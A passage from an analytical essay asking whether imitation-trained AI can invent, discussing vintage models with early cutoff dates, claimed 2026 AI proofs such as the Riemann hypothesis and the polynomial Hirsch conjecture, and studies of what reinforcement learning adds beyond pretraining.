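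Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understood the idea of an inverse. It may have, but a model that copied the line and occasionally changed a sign would also succeed within 100 attempts. The exercise resembles Byrnes's linear-algebra test, because a whole field is missing from the training data and the model has to learn it from its context window. The results so far fit his prediction, but they also fit the simpler explanation that these models are weak at everything.

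Levine and colleagues trained a second model with talkie's design and the same amount of computation, but on modern web text, to separate the effects of old data from those of small size. The modern model did better on standard tests overall, though the two performed similarly on basic language and arithmetic. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Software had to read the old pages from scans, and its transcription errors probably explain some of the rest. In a separate experiment, models trained on software transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on transcriptions made by people. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

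In April, Levine and colleagues were training a larger successor, comparable to GPT-3, which they hoped to release in the summer of 2026. They estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. They don't seem to have released either model yet.

### Keeping the future out

When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, a version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed several of his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter model had also learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. It could even answer some questions about the 1950s, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a report in *Nature*.

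Such leaks are hard to stop, because a book from 1925 may have an introduction from 1960, and library catalogues contain wrong dates. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues took more precautions when they built TypewriterLM, a model with 7.2 billion weights and a cutoff of 1913 (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). They removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details from a collection of 54 billion tokens. They also asked several vintage models about 1,744 historical events. Even the leakiest models gave correct information about events after their cutoffs less than 1% of the time.

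Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to multi-volume series. Libraries had catalogued each series under the year of its first volume, so the later volumes passed the date filter.

Even a very low rate of leaks could ruin an Einstein test. At 100,000 tokens per book, 54 billion tokens is about half a million books. If one in 100,000 is a modern book with the wrong date, the collection contains about five of them, and one might be a physics textbook. But because leaks can only help a model, they cast doubt on its successes and not on its failures.

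Modern knowledge can also enter a model during later training. To turn talkie into a chatbot, Levine and colleagues used old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its answers and trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, an earlier version wrote like a web article made up of lists.

A judge can pass on knowledge as well as style. Each time it picks the better of two answers, it conveys up to one bit of information, so 10,000 choices can convey up to 10,000 bits, far more than a short description of a scientific theory takes. The judge can convey the theory without mentioning it, by preferring answers that happen to be closer to it.

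Luo and colleagues reduced this risk by restricting the words in the answers they used in later training. Apart from a short list of common words such as "the", every word in an answer had to come from a passage written before 1913. A modern model wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, but people checked them for knowledge from 1913 or later.

### A model from before 1900

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has come closest to running the test that Hassabis described. Hla trained Machina Mirabilis, a model with 3.3 billion weights, on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Hla gave it descriptions of physical phenomena that nineteenth-century theories couldn't explain, to see whether it could arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity.

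One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. If light is a wave, brighter light should knock them out with more energy. In fact brighter light only knocks out more of them, and their energy depends on the colour. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light comes in packets, each with an energy proportional to its frequency $f$. An electron that absorbs one packet escapes with an energy of at most

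$$E = hf - W,$$

where $h$ is a constant and $W$ is the energy needed to leave the metal. For sodium, $W$ is about 2.3 electronvolts. A packet of violet light carries about 3.1, so electrons come out with up to 0.8. A packet of deep red light carries about 1.8, so red light frees no electrons however bright it is.

In one answer about this effect, Machina Mirabilis wrote that light breaks up into a great many separate pulses. Zhang describes this as close to Einstein's idea. The answer includes the packets but not the link between a packet's energy and its colour, which is what explains the experiment. The model could also have taken the phrase from a discussion of X-rays, since the physicist George Stokes suggested in 1897 that X-rays were a great many independent pulses in the ether, the substance thought to carry light.

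Most of the other answers failed. Zhang reports that the model could write plausible physics without understanding why anything happened, and that it mostly imitated how old texts discuss physics. Hla is also cautious about what the successful answers mean.

Pretraining is the stage that tests imitation of nineteenth-century people, and after pretraining alone the model favoured classical concepts. The more interesting answers came after later stages that modern models had helped to shape. Luo and colleagues note that Hla's instruction training used answers that modern language models had written freely. Those models had already learned quantum mechanics, so the hint of packets could have come from them.

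We should expect classical answers from a good imitator as well as a poor one, since nearly all physicists in 1899 would have given them too. But Machina Mirabilis is clearly a poor imitator, and it was unlikely to discover quantum mechanics when it can't do school science. Luo and colleagues tested it, under the name GPT-1900, on multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. On the harder set, the pretrained model got 24% right. Guessing would get about 25%, since most of these questions have four possible answers.

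### Can a language model jump?

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks a much stronger language model would fail too. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's division of reasoning into three kinds. Deduction works out what follows from a rule, induction finds a rule that fits many cases, and abduction guesses an explanation for something puzzling, as a doctor does when a patient has an odd symptom. Zahavy thinks language models are already good at induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but that they can't make the abductive jump from experience to new axioms.

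The argument rests on the history of general relativity. Newton's theory of gravity already worked extremely well, and experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that all bodies fall at the same rate. The one known problem was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A system that learned only by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no errors to reduce. It also could not have deduced general relativity's axioms, because deduction starts from axioms.

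Zahavy thinks Einstein found them by imagining physical sensations. In Newton's physics, a body's inertial mass $m_i$ measures how hard it is to accelerate, and its gravitational mass $m_g$ measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. A falling body therefore obeys

$$m_i a = m_g g,$$

and since the two masses are equal, every body falls with the same acceleration, $a=g$. Newton's theory gives no reason why they should be equal. Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed box in deep space, with something pulling the box upwards at an acceleration of $g$. If the physicist lets go of a hammer and a feather, the floor rises to meet both at the same moment. To the physicist, this looks and feels exactly like gravity. Einstein concluded that no experiment inside the box could tell the two apart, and built his theory on that principle. On Zahavy's account, a language model has never felt anything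 fall, so it couldn't have done this.

Zahavy concedes that a current language model starting from Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of general relativity. It might even have found the mistake that made Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann abandon nearly correct equations in 1913, which delayed Einstein by about two years.

The premise about missing errors is right for a system that learns from the movements of planets, but a language model learns from text. Its log loss depends on how well it predicts what physicists write, and the accuracy of Newton's predictions doesn't make that easy. Physicists often write about conflicts between theories, even when every measurement agrees with both. For example, Newton's gravity acts instantly across any distance, but Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light. Zahavy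 agrees that a conflict of this kind motivated Einstein and that an AI system could have noticed it.

Language models do encounter abduction in their training, because human text is full of diagnoses, detective stories and attempts to work out what somebody meant. Zahavy also accepts that ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require inferring a hidden rule from two to five examples, already tests the logical part of the jump. So the argument depends mainly on the claim that physical imagination is necessary.

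The evidence for that claim is Einstein's own description of his thinking, in which words seemed to play no part. People aren't always reliable about how they think, but even if he was right, it wouldn't follow that this was the only way to reach the idea. Einstein had never been in a box in deep space, and the facts he needed were in print. The thought experiment takes only a few sentences to describe. But nobody has shown that a language model would think of the box without having read about it, and Zahavy may well be right that thinking of it is the hardest part.

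Zahavy's argument therefore doesn't show that language models are "structurally incapable" of the jump, especially since he supports the claim with one historical case and no new experiment. The argument also isn't specifically about imitation. Zahavy proposes giving an AI system a simulated world in which it can act and see what happens, and a system could learn to use such a world by imitating people who use one. He limits the claim to the physical sciences, so AI's recent successes in mathematics don't refute it.

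The existing tests are weaker evidence about Zahavy's claim than they seem. Hla's prompts for general relativity included the thought experiment about the accelerating box, so Machina Mirabilis was given the jump and failed at the part that Zahavy thinks a good language model could manage. The test Hassabis proposed has a cutoff of 1911, so its training texts could also contain the jump. A fairer test would use only texts from before 1907 and leave the box out of the prompt.

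### Substitutes for an old library

Vintage models are weak because there isn't much old text, so some researchers have tried to test discovery without using old text. One approach is to make up the world that the system has to explain. In 2025, Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on the paths of planets in many simulated solar systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits, but when the researchers looked for the law of gravity behind its answers, they found a different wrong law for each group of systems.

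A wrong law can fit one solar system well. Newton's force falls with the square of the distance. The Earth's distance from the sun stays within about 1.7% of its average, and over that range a force that falls with the cube of the distance differs from Newton's by less than 2%. One simple law covers all the planets, but this becomes obvious only from comparing planets at very different distances or in different solar systems. Log loss rewards accurate predictions, which a collection of local rules can make.

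Zahavy cites this work as evidence that models settle for shortcuts. But The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* points out that the main experiments used a model with only 109 million weights, thousands of times smaller than the largest language models, although the researchers also tested some well-known language models. Another problem with using this work as evidence about imitation is that the main model was trained on the movements of planets. Its training data contained no examples of people asking why planets move, comparing theories or rejecting one, so it had no scientists to imitate.

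A better test for current language models would use a world with unfamiliar laws and let the model choose experiments. For example, the force between two objects might be 8 units at a distance of 1 and 1 unit at a distance of 2, which fits a force that falls with the cube of the distance, because $2^3=8$. The model couldn't just recite Newton's law of gravity. But it would already know what a force law is and that it should measure how the force changes with distance, ideas that took people a very long time to work out. The test would therefore mostly measure what Boden calls exploratory creativity.

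The other approach is to disguise real discoveries. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, rewords landmark discoveries as puzzles without their technical vocabulary and asks a language model to reconstruct the solutions, to test whether it can reason them out rather than recite them.

Rewording a discovery as a puzzle makes it harder for a model to recognise, but can't remove it from the weights. Suppose a puzzle describes a clerk who has pictures for hundreds of goods and has to record a stranger's name, which can't be drawn. A modern model would probably suggest using pictures of things whose names sound similar. It might have worked this out or recognised the rebus principle, and the answer wouldn't show which. Presenting the problem as a puzzle also reveals that it has a neat solution.

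Success on a disguised puzzle is weak evidence of invention, but failure by a strong model would be more informative, since the model has had every advantage. Tests set in invented worlds partly avoid the problem that a model may remember the answer. Vintage models avoid it best if their training text includes nothing written after the cutoff date, but they are much less capable.

### What would count as evidence

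Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 1,800 times as much computation as training talkie. This estimate assumes that computation grows roughly with the number of weights multiplied by the number of training tokens, which was about 15 trillion for Llama. The collections of old texts also contain very little science. Royal Society papers make up only 0.13% of TypewriterLM's training text, though some of the books are also scientific.

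Modern tests somewhat exaggerate the weakness of vintage models, because the language of the tests is unfamiliar to these models. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a set of common-sense questions in old-fashioned prose, the score of Hla's pretrained model rose from 32% to 36%. The score of Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, fell from 66% to 54%, but was still well above that of Hla's model.

*Chronologic* (2026), a set of tests of how well language models represent the past, shows that a vintage model can imitate a period's style well but its knowledge poorly. When the tests compared the probabilities that models gave to possible answers, talkie's pretrained version had the best results in every category. Models trained mainly on recent text sometimes did worse than chance because they gave higher probabilities to wrong answers that sounded more modern. But when the models had to write their own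 answers, the two versions of talkie scored 20 and 23 on questions of knowledge, while Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98. Matching the style of a period evidently takes much less ability than knowing what its experts knew, and discovering something new would presumably take more still.

So far, vintage models provide little evidence about whether imitation can lead to invention. They are so weak that they would probably fail even if it can, and their occasional successes could be due to later text leaking into their training data or to the influence of modern judges.

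A convincing result in favour of imitation would have to come from the pretrained model, before any modern system had judged its answers. Others would need to be able to search its training text for leaks. The model should also make a specific prediction and explain it, not just produce a suggestive phrase. In the photoelectric case, it should say that dim violet light frees electrons from sodium but bright red light doesn't, and why.

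How people choose among a model's answers also matters. If a model writes 1,000 theories and a modern physicist picks the right one, the physicist has supplied up to 10 bits of information, since $2^{10}$ is about 1,000. More importantly, the physicist has judged the theories already knowing the answer, while scientists at the time had to judge without knowing it. A fairer test would have the model rank its own theories, or choose experiments and reject the theories that the results contradict.

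Evidence that imitation doesn't let a model invent as people do would require a much stronger model. It would have to know the physics of its period about as well as the physicists did, solve their ordinary problems, and still fail to make discoveries they went on to make. Failing to make a single discovery wouldn't be enough, since nearly all physicists also failed to discover general relativity. Smaller advances would make a better test, because many people made them. Levine and colleagues suggest inventions from just after talkie's cutoff, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935 and Chester Carlson's patent of 1942 for the process behind the photocopier. With a few hundred such cases, researchers could compare the model's success rate with that of engineers at the time and see how quickly the model's rate falls for inventions further beyond the cutoff.

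If a strong vintage model did well on inventions from the first few years after its cutoff but failed completely on later ones, the result would support Byrnes more than Zahavy, because the model could take a new step but couldn't build on it. To check, researchers could train the model on its own successful inventions and test it again on the following decade. If it then succeeded, the original failure would have come from its fixed weights, and the model would have learned how to invent from people's writing before 1931.

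## What the discoveries of current AI systems show

Vintage models have discovered almost nothing, but in 2026 much stronger AI systems settled hundreds of mathematical questions that people had tried and failed to answer. Mathematics is a good place to look for invention because software can check whether a proof is correct. It is harder to tell how inventive the proofs were, and harder still to tell how much imitation contributed to them.

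### Old tools in new places

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a three-by-three grid give 12 such pairs. Erdős thought that for large numbers of points, a slightly skewed grid was close to the best arrangement. The model found a better one, which gains about 1% more pairs each time the number of points doubles. At that rate it takes about 70 doublings, or $10^{21}$ points, to get twice as many pairs, but Erdős had expected almost no gain.

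The construction was new, but its tools came from algebraic number theory, where specialists had used them for decades. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports the mathematician Thomas Bloom's view that people had missed it because finding it meant spending serious time on the problem, betting that Erdős was wrong, translating the grid into more complicated number systems, and knowing a rather specialised theory. The model did all of this, which Bloom attributed to "superhuman levels of patience" and familiarity with a vast range of techniques.

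The model had to do more than keep trying combinations. The natural generalisation is to choose one richer number system and take larger and larger pieces of it. Will Sawin, another mathematician who studied the proof, explained that this only gives Erdős's figure again. The model instead kept the scale fixed and moved to a richer number system at every step. Sawin said it would not have been obvious to anyone why this works. In Boden's terms the model's idea was a combination, but more like the metal violin than the pink microphone.

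Some discoveries need less insight. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim about when certain polynomial functions can be reversed. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* quotes Andrew Blumberg as saying that this was exactly what he would expect of AI. There are many polynomials, and machines are better than people at going through them.

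On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Most of the results came from one fixed procedure, which used about as much computing for each result as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. OpenAI published roughly one family for every 11 problems, so the model usually didn't produce anything the company thought worth releasing.

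Many of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had one. Human readers had to check the rest, and the day after the release OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised another fourteen.

### A shape too large to search for

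The polynomial Hirsch conjecture comes from linear programming, which companies use to find the cheapest plan that meets a set of limits. The possible plans form a shape with flat sides and many dimensions, called a polytope, and the cheapest plan is at one of its corners. The simplex method, a classic way to find it, moves from corner to corner along the edges. In its textbook form, the method can't always be fast if some corners are a very large number of edges apart.

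In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that for a shape with $n$ sides in $d$ dimensions, the walk from one corner to another never takes more than $n-d$ steps. A cube has six sides and three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three steps apart. Francisco Santos disproved this in 2010, but only by about 5%, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. Mathematicians then asked whether some polynomial, such as $n^2d$, always gives enough steps. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a proof that none does.

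This discovery was also a construction, but nobody could have found it by going through examples. Huiberts, relying on an AI model's reading of the proof, says that the smallest shape the proof constructs has $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions, a number that would take ten billion billion digits to write out. The model that found the construction had to reason about a whole family of shapes that no computer could ever store.

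Huiberts hadn't read the proof and believed it because it came with a Lean certificate. She and others had already shown that the simplex method becomes fast if you slightly disturb the limits, and she immediately concluded from the new result that these disturbances provably help. Experts had tried the problem before. Kalai (2026) recalls in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that he ran an open online collaboration on it in 2010. On the same day as the Hirsch result, OpenAI also released a proof of the sunflower conjecture, on which Kalai had run another collaboration.

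It is unclear how much help the model had. In *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, Faisal (2026) notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed the computing time, the request it gave the model or how far its researchers steered the work.

### A proof with a record of how it came about

We can learn more from the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, because there is a record of the order in which its ideas appeared. The conjecture is about when quantum computers can beat ordinary ones. For some yes-or-no problems, a quantum computer needs to read exponentially less of its input than an ordinary one, but the known examples rely on special structure in the input, such as a repeating pattern. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis wanted to show that some such structure is necessary.

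They reduced this to a question about polynomials. Let $p$ be a polynomial of degree $d$ that takes $n$ bits and gives a number from 0 to 1. The influence of bit $i$ measures how much $p$ changes when that bit flips:

$$\mathrm{Inf}_i(p)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[(p(x)-p(x^{i}))^2\big],$$

where $x^i$ is $x$ with bit $i$ flipped and the average is over all inputs. If $p$ is the average of 100 bits, flipping one bit changes it by 0.01, so each bit has an influence of 0.0001. The conjecture says that if $p$ varies and its degree is low, some bit must have a reasonably large influence. Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, gives a lower limit of $(\mathrm{Var}(p)/d)^7$. An ordinary computer can therefore keep reading the most influential remaining bit until, on most inputs, the rest hardly matter.

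David Turturean built the research system at Physical Superintelligence, a start-up, and ran many instances of an unreleased Anthropic model in it. The instances looked for existing ideas, proposed and tested new ones, and supervised one another. They wrote the first complete proof on the third day, and Lean then checked it.

Four theorists later rewrote the proof for other experts and traced where each part came from (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*). They explain that it relies on an idea called a fractional certificate. Suppose 101 people all vote yes in a majority vote. Any 51 of the votes are an ordinary certificate, because they settle the result however the other people vote. A fractional certificate gives each vote a weight, chosen so that any change that reverses the result must involve votes with a total weight of at least 1. Here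 each vote can have a weight of 1/51, so the weights add up to 101/51, or about 2, compared with the 51 votes in an ordinary certificate.

Researchers had been using fractional certificates since 2013, and others had shown that low-degree polynomials always have small ones. Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang had proposed a similar way to prove the conjecture, but it depended on an inequality that Blanc and colleagues disprove with a counterexample. The AI system's proof uses a different inequality, which connects the average size of the certificates to the largest influence. Blanc and colleagues knew of no earlier proof of this inequality, even for ordinary certificates.

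To prove it, the system had to show that one can rearrange a set of points while obeying certain constraints. Some rearrangements break the constraints and can't be repaired. The proof adds up all the rearrangements with plus and minus signs, so that many cancel, and then shows that any rearrangement that remains can be repaired. Blanc and colleagues call this step "magical" and say it is entirely different from any proof they know of the classical inequality that it extends. It also generalises a lemma that David Reimer published in 2000, which the model's instances had taken from the literature at the start.

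The system proposed the main inequality first and found the tools to prove it afterwards. After finishing, the instances reworked their own intermediate results and improved the exponent in the limit from 22 to 11 and then to 7. If $\mathrm{Var}(p)/d$ is 0.1, this raises the guaranteed influence from $10^{-22}$ to $10^{-7}$.

Byrnes doubted that models with fixed weights could build one new idea on another, but these models did so on a small scale. Turturean doesn't describe any retraining during the run, so the models apparently passed on their results in writing, like the mathematicians Byrnes imagined hiring and dismissing after an hour. But Byrnes's prediction was about whole new fields, and this run lasted only days and stayed within a field whose basic concepts the model already knew.

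### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is a conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the standard formula overestimates the number by about 38,000. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error for primes below $x$ never grows much faster than $\sqrt{x}$, which is a million when $x$ is a trillion. In October, OpenAI's model proved a weaker version, in which the error can grow like $x^{7/8}$, or about 32 billion for the same $x$.

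On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read. Lean can confirm that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but people have to check that the statement is the right one. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed the next day that the statement matched the version in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean. Separate programs then checked the proof itself. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

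The blogger thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge had wanted to combine two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he led Claude to a similar setting for the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him. Their argument derives from Sergei Stepanov's argument for a related problem, which uses a polynomial that has the same root many times over. Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated root. The ideas from the simplified setting led Alpöge and Claude to try imitating one with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude proposed the chain's length.

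So the person chose the approach, and the model supplied steps that he found astonishing. Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert on the parts Claude had worked out. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* quotes the number theorist Frank Calegari as saying that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things".

### Has an AI system produced a new concept?

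In March 2026, in the comments on his post about continual learning, Byrnes wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had not come up with useful new conceptual frames. He used this as part of his evidence that the models can't go far beyond the concepts in their training data. The systems of late 2026 have solved far harder problems, but that doesn't show that they have produced new concepts.

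A concept matters when people use it to think about problems other than the one it came from. A definition can be new without meeting that standard. A short program could produce 10,000 definitions by filling in the sentence "a space in which every set with property P also has property Q" with 100 choices each for P and Q. Some would probably be new, and a few might even be useful.

By that test, there doesn't seem to be a clear example yet. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, found familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof, including many that people "had toyed with" but never put together. At first glance, he thought the proof of the full hypothesis had "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard said it was too early to know how much of it was deep new theory and how much was existing technique. Both comments are in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics'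 greatest challenge*, which also quotes Kevin Buzzard, who helped verify the proof, as saying that we know the proof is correct but "just don't know what the proof is".

The inequality behind the Aaronson–Ambainis proof is probably the best candidate so far. Blanc and colleagues state it in one line, explain how it differs from earlier ones, and identify by-products they consider interesting in their own right. But it is a new tool built from existing concepts, and nobody has had time to do much with it.

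People have also started to build on what AI systems find. In August, after more than 600 failed approaches to the Riemann hypothesis, an unreleased version of Claude made progress on a related problem. Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis* describes how Youness Lamzouri, of the University of Lorraine, then confirmed the result by a more intuitive route and went further. In this case, much of the understanding came from a person. Lamzouri compared Claude to big machines that dig up an artefact, and said that people dig slowly because they want to know how it came to be there.

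A few weeks is a very short time to judge a concept. Hermann Grassmann published much of what we now call linear algebra in 1844. Mathematicians mostly ignored it for decades, so its influence in 1845 would not have shown that he had invented anything.

Byrnes's description may therefore still be accurate, but it supports his conclusion much less than it did in March. That month, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Terence Tao said mathematicians were fairly sure that the Riemann hypothesis would require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If the proof turns out to contain a new type of mathematics, an AI system helped create it. If it doesn't, recombining existing ideas can take a system much further than most experts believed, and a lack of new concepts is less of a limitation than it sounds.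 Either way, it would be hard to argue that AI systems stay close to what people have already worked out.

A model can be superb at using the mathematics of 2026 but unable to create the new concepts that mathematics will need by 2126. Solving today's open problems does not directly test whether it can create them.

### An enzyme that two groups found

Outside mathematics, it can be hard to establish even that a discovery was the AI system's own. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted to edit genes. In October, CNN reported a complaint from Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen. Mestre called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen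 team had shared with Claude.

Mestre didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. According to The New York Times, Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them.

If Anthropic is right, information from Copenhagen did not reach the agents by the obvious route. But that doesn't settle how independent the agents were, because even a very small hint can greatly narrow a search. Suppose the databases contain a million families of genes. Picking out one takes only about 20 bits of information, since $2^{20}$ is about a million, and a single well-chosen word in a prompt could narrow the search almost as much. A researcher who knew which parts of the field looked promising might give such a hint without noticing.

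It's also quite possible that both groups found the same thing separately. They were studying the same branch of nature, and scientists often make the same discovery at about the same time. To tell these possibilities apart, an outsider would need the instructions the agents received, a record of what they tried and dropped, and a record of the conversations in which the Copenhagen team described its work.

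Lean can check whether a mathematical proof is correct, but not where the idea came from. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that OpenAI didn't publish the prompts behind its manuscripts. The training data is unlikely to have contained an unnoticed complete proof of a famous open problem, but it might have contained a decisive lemma or a suggestion about where to look. In early October nobody yet knew what the enzymes did, so it was also unclear how important that discovery was, whoever had made it.

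### What did imitation contribute?

None of these systems relied only on imitating people. OpenAI has said little about how it trained its 2026 model. For the model that reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, it used new reinforcement learning methods and a great deal of computing for each answer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold*. Turturean's system had many instances test one another's ideas. So these successes don't show that imitation alone would have been enough.

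Bloom's explanation of the Erdős result suggests how credit might be divided between imitation and reinforcement learning. The model's familiarity with number theory presumably came mostly from predicting what number theorists write. Its persistence is harder to attribute to imitation. Mathematicians get tired of problems and respect Erdős's opinion, so a faithful imitator would give up about as often as they do and would rarely spend days trying to prove him wrong. Reinforcement learning rewards a correct answer even if the method was unfashionable.

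Being able to recognise progress during a search may matter even more. If each correct step can be confirmed before the search moves on, a long series of unlikely steps becomes feasible, as it did when people preserved the steps towards writing. AlphaGo's search likewise kept good moves that its imitation network rarely proposed. Lean helps less because it can confirm that a step is valid, but not that it brings a proof closer.

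In such a search the imitator may supply every idea, but without the search nobody would ever see the result.

### Sampling a model many times

Researchers have tried to measure how much reinforcement learning itself adds. If it only makes a model more likely to do things that it could already do, then the abilities came from pretraining. The usual test follows the same rule as talkie's Python exercises, and counts a problem as solved if any of many attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

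$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems, and after reinforcement learning it has a 90% chance of solving each of 60 of them and no chance of solving the other 40. With one attempt at each problem, the base model solves about 5 and the trained model about 54. With about 18 attempts, both solve about 60. With 100 attempts, the base model solves about 99 and the trained model still solves only 60.

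Yang Yue and colleagues found this pattern in 2025, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They tested models on mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. The base models also already gave a fairly high probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote.

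A high score after many attempts can mislead, because a model may reach the right answer by luck. In one of the contests that Yue and colleagues used, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses have a 63% chance of including the right one. The researchers therefore read some of the base models' reasoning on the hardest problems, and found at least one sound solution for most of those problems.

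They also found that a model trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions could solve problems that it couldn't solve before. In this comparison, imitation added abilities, while reinforcement learning mostly made existing ones more reliable. But the stronger model had itself been trained with reinforcement learning, so the model imitating it was not learning only from people.

Two more studies from 2025 suggest that base models can do more than their usual answers indicate. Aayush Karan and Yilun Du tried to get better answers from base models without further training. They chose whole answers with probability proportional to $p^4$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the answer. This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each word separately.

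For example, suppose that one opening word has a probability of 0.4 and leads to a single answer, while another has a probability of 0.6 and leads to six answers with a probability of 0.1 each. At a temperature of 1/4, the program picks the first word about 16% of the time. If it instead raises the probabilities of whole answers to the fourth power, it picks the first word about 98% of the time, because each of the six alternatives is unlikely. On a standard set of mathematics problems, this method raised one model's score from about 50% to 75%, compared with about 79% after reinforcement learning. It used no correct answers or reward, but it had to generate several times as much text.

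Constantin Venhoff and colleagues found directions in a base model's internal activity that correspond to reasoning habits such as checking a result or going back to try something else. They used a model trained to reason to determine when to switch these on in the base model. In the best case, this closed 91% of the performance gap between the two models, although the researchers adjusted the base model at only about 12% of the tokens. They concluded that base models can already reason and that further training mostly teaches them when to do it. But deciding when to abandon an approach is a large part of solving a hard problem, and the base model relied on the other model for that.

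These base models may also not be pure imitators of people. Many of the experiments used Qwen models, and the developers of Qwen2.5-Math had included text written by an earlier, further-trained model in its pretraining data. Rulin Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math improved a great deal even when it was rewarded at random, while models from other families mostly didn't. Random rewards can hardly have taught it mathematics, so reinforcement learning must have brought out something from pretraining. The result also shows that findings about Qwen may not hold for other models.

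### Evidence that reinforcement learning adds something

Researchers at Nvidia thought earlier experiments had stopped too soon. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a model of 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. The original model failed at some kinds of puzzle however many attempts it had, while the trained model usually solved them. One of these kinds was not included in the extra training.

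The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests, where the original already did fairly well, the trained model solved fewer problems than the original when both had many attempts, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. Later in 2025, Fang Wu and colleagues examined several trained models, including this one, and found that the models had generally lost more correct solutions than they had gained.

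Lifan Yuan and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with imitation, using invented functions that rearrange strings of letters. They first taught a model what each function did, then gave it reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the result of another. The model also improved on problems with longer chains than any it had practised. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same problems didn't produce this improvement. This is some of the more direct evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a skill that imitating similar examples doesn't, though the skill was combining functions the model already knew.

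These findings conflict less than they seem to. In December 2025, Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue trained small models from scratch on artificial problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Reinforcement learning produced new abilities when the problems were slightly too hard for the model, but added little on problems that pretraining had already covered well. Models could carry a skill over to another setting only if they had seen some of that setting in pretraining, though 1% of the data could be enough.

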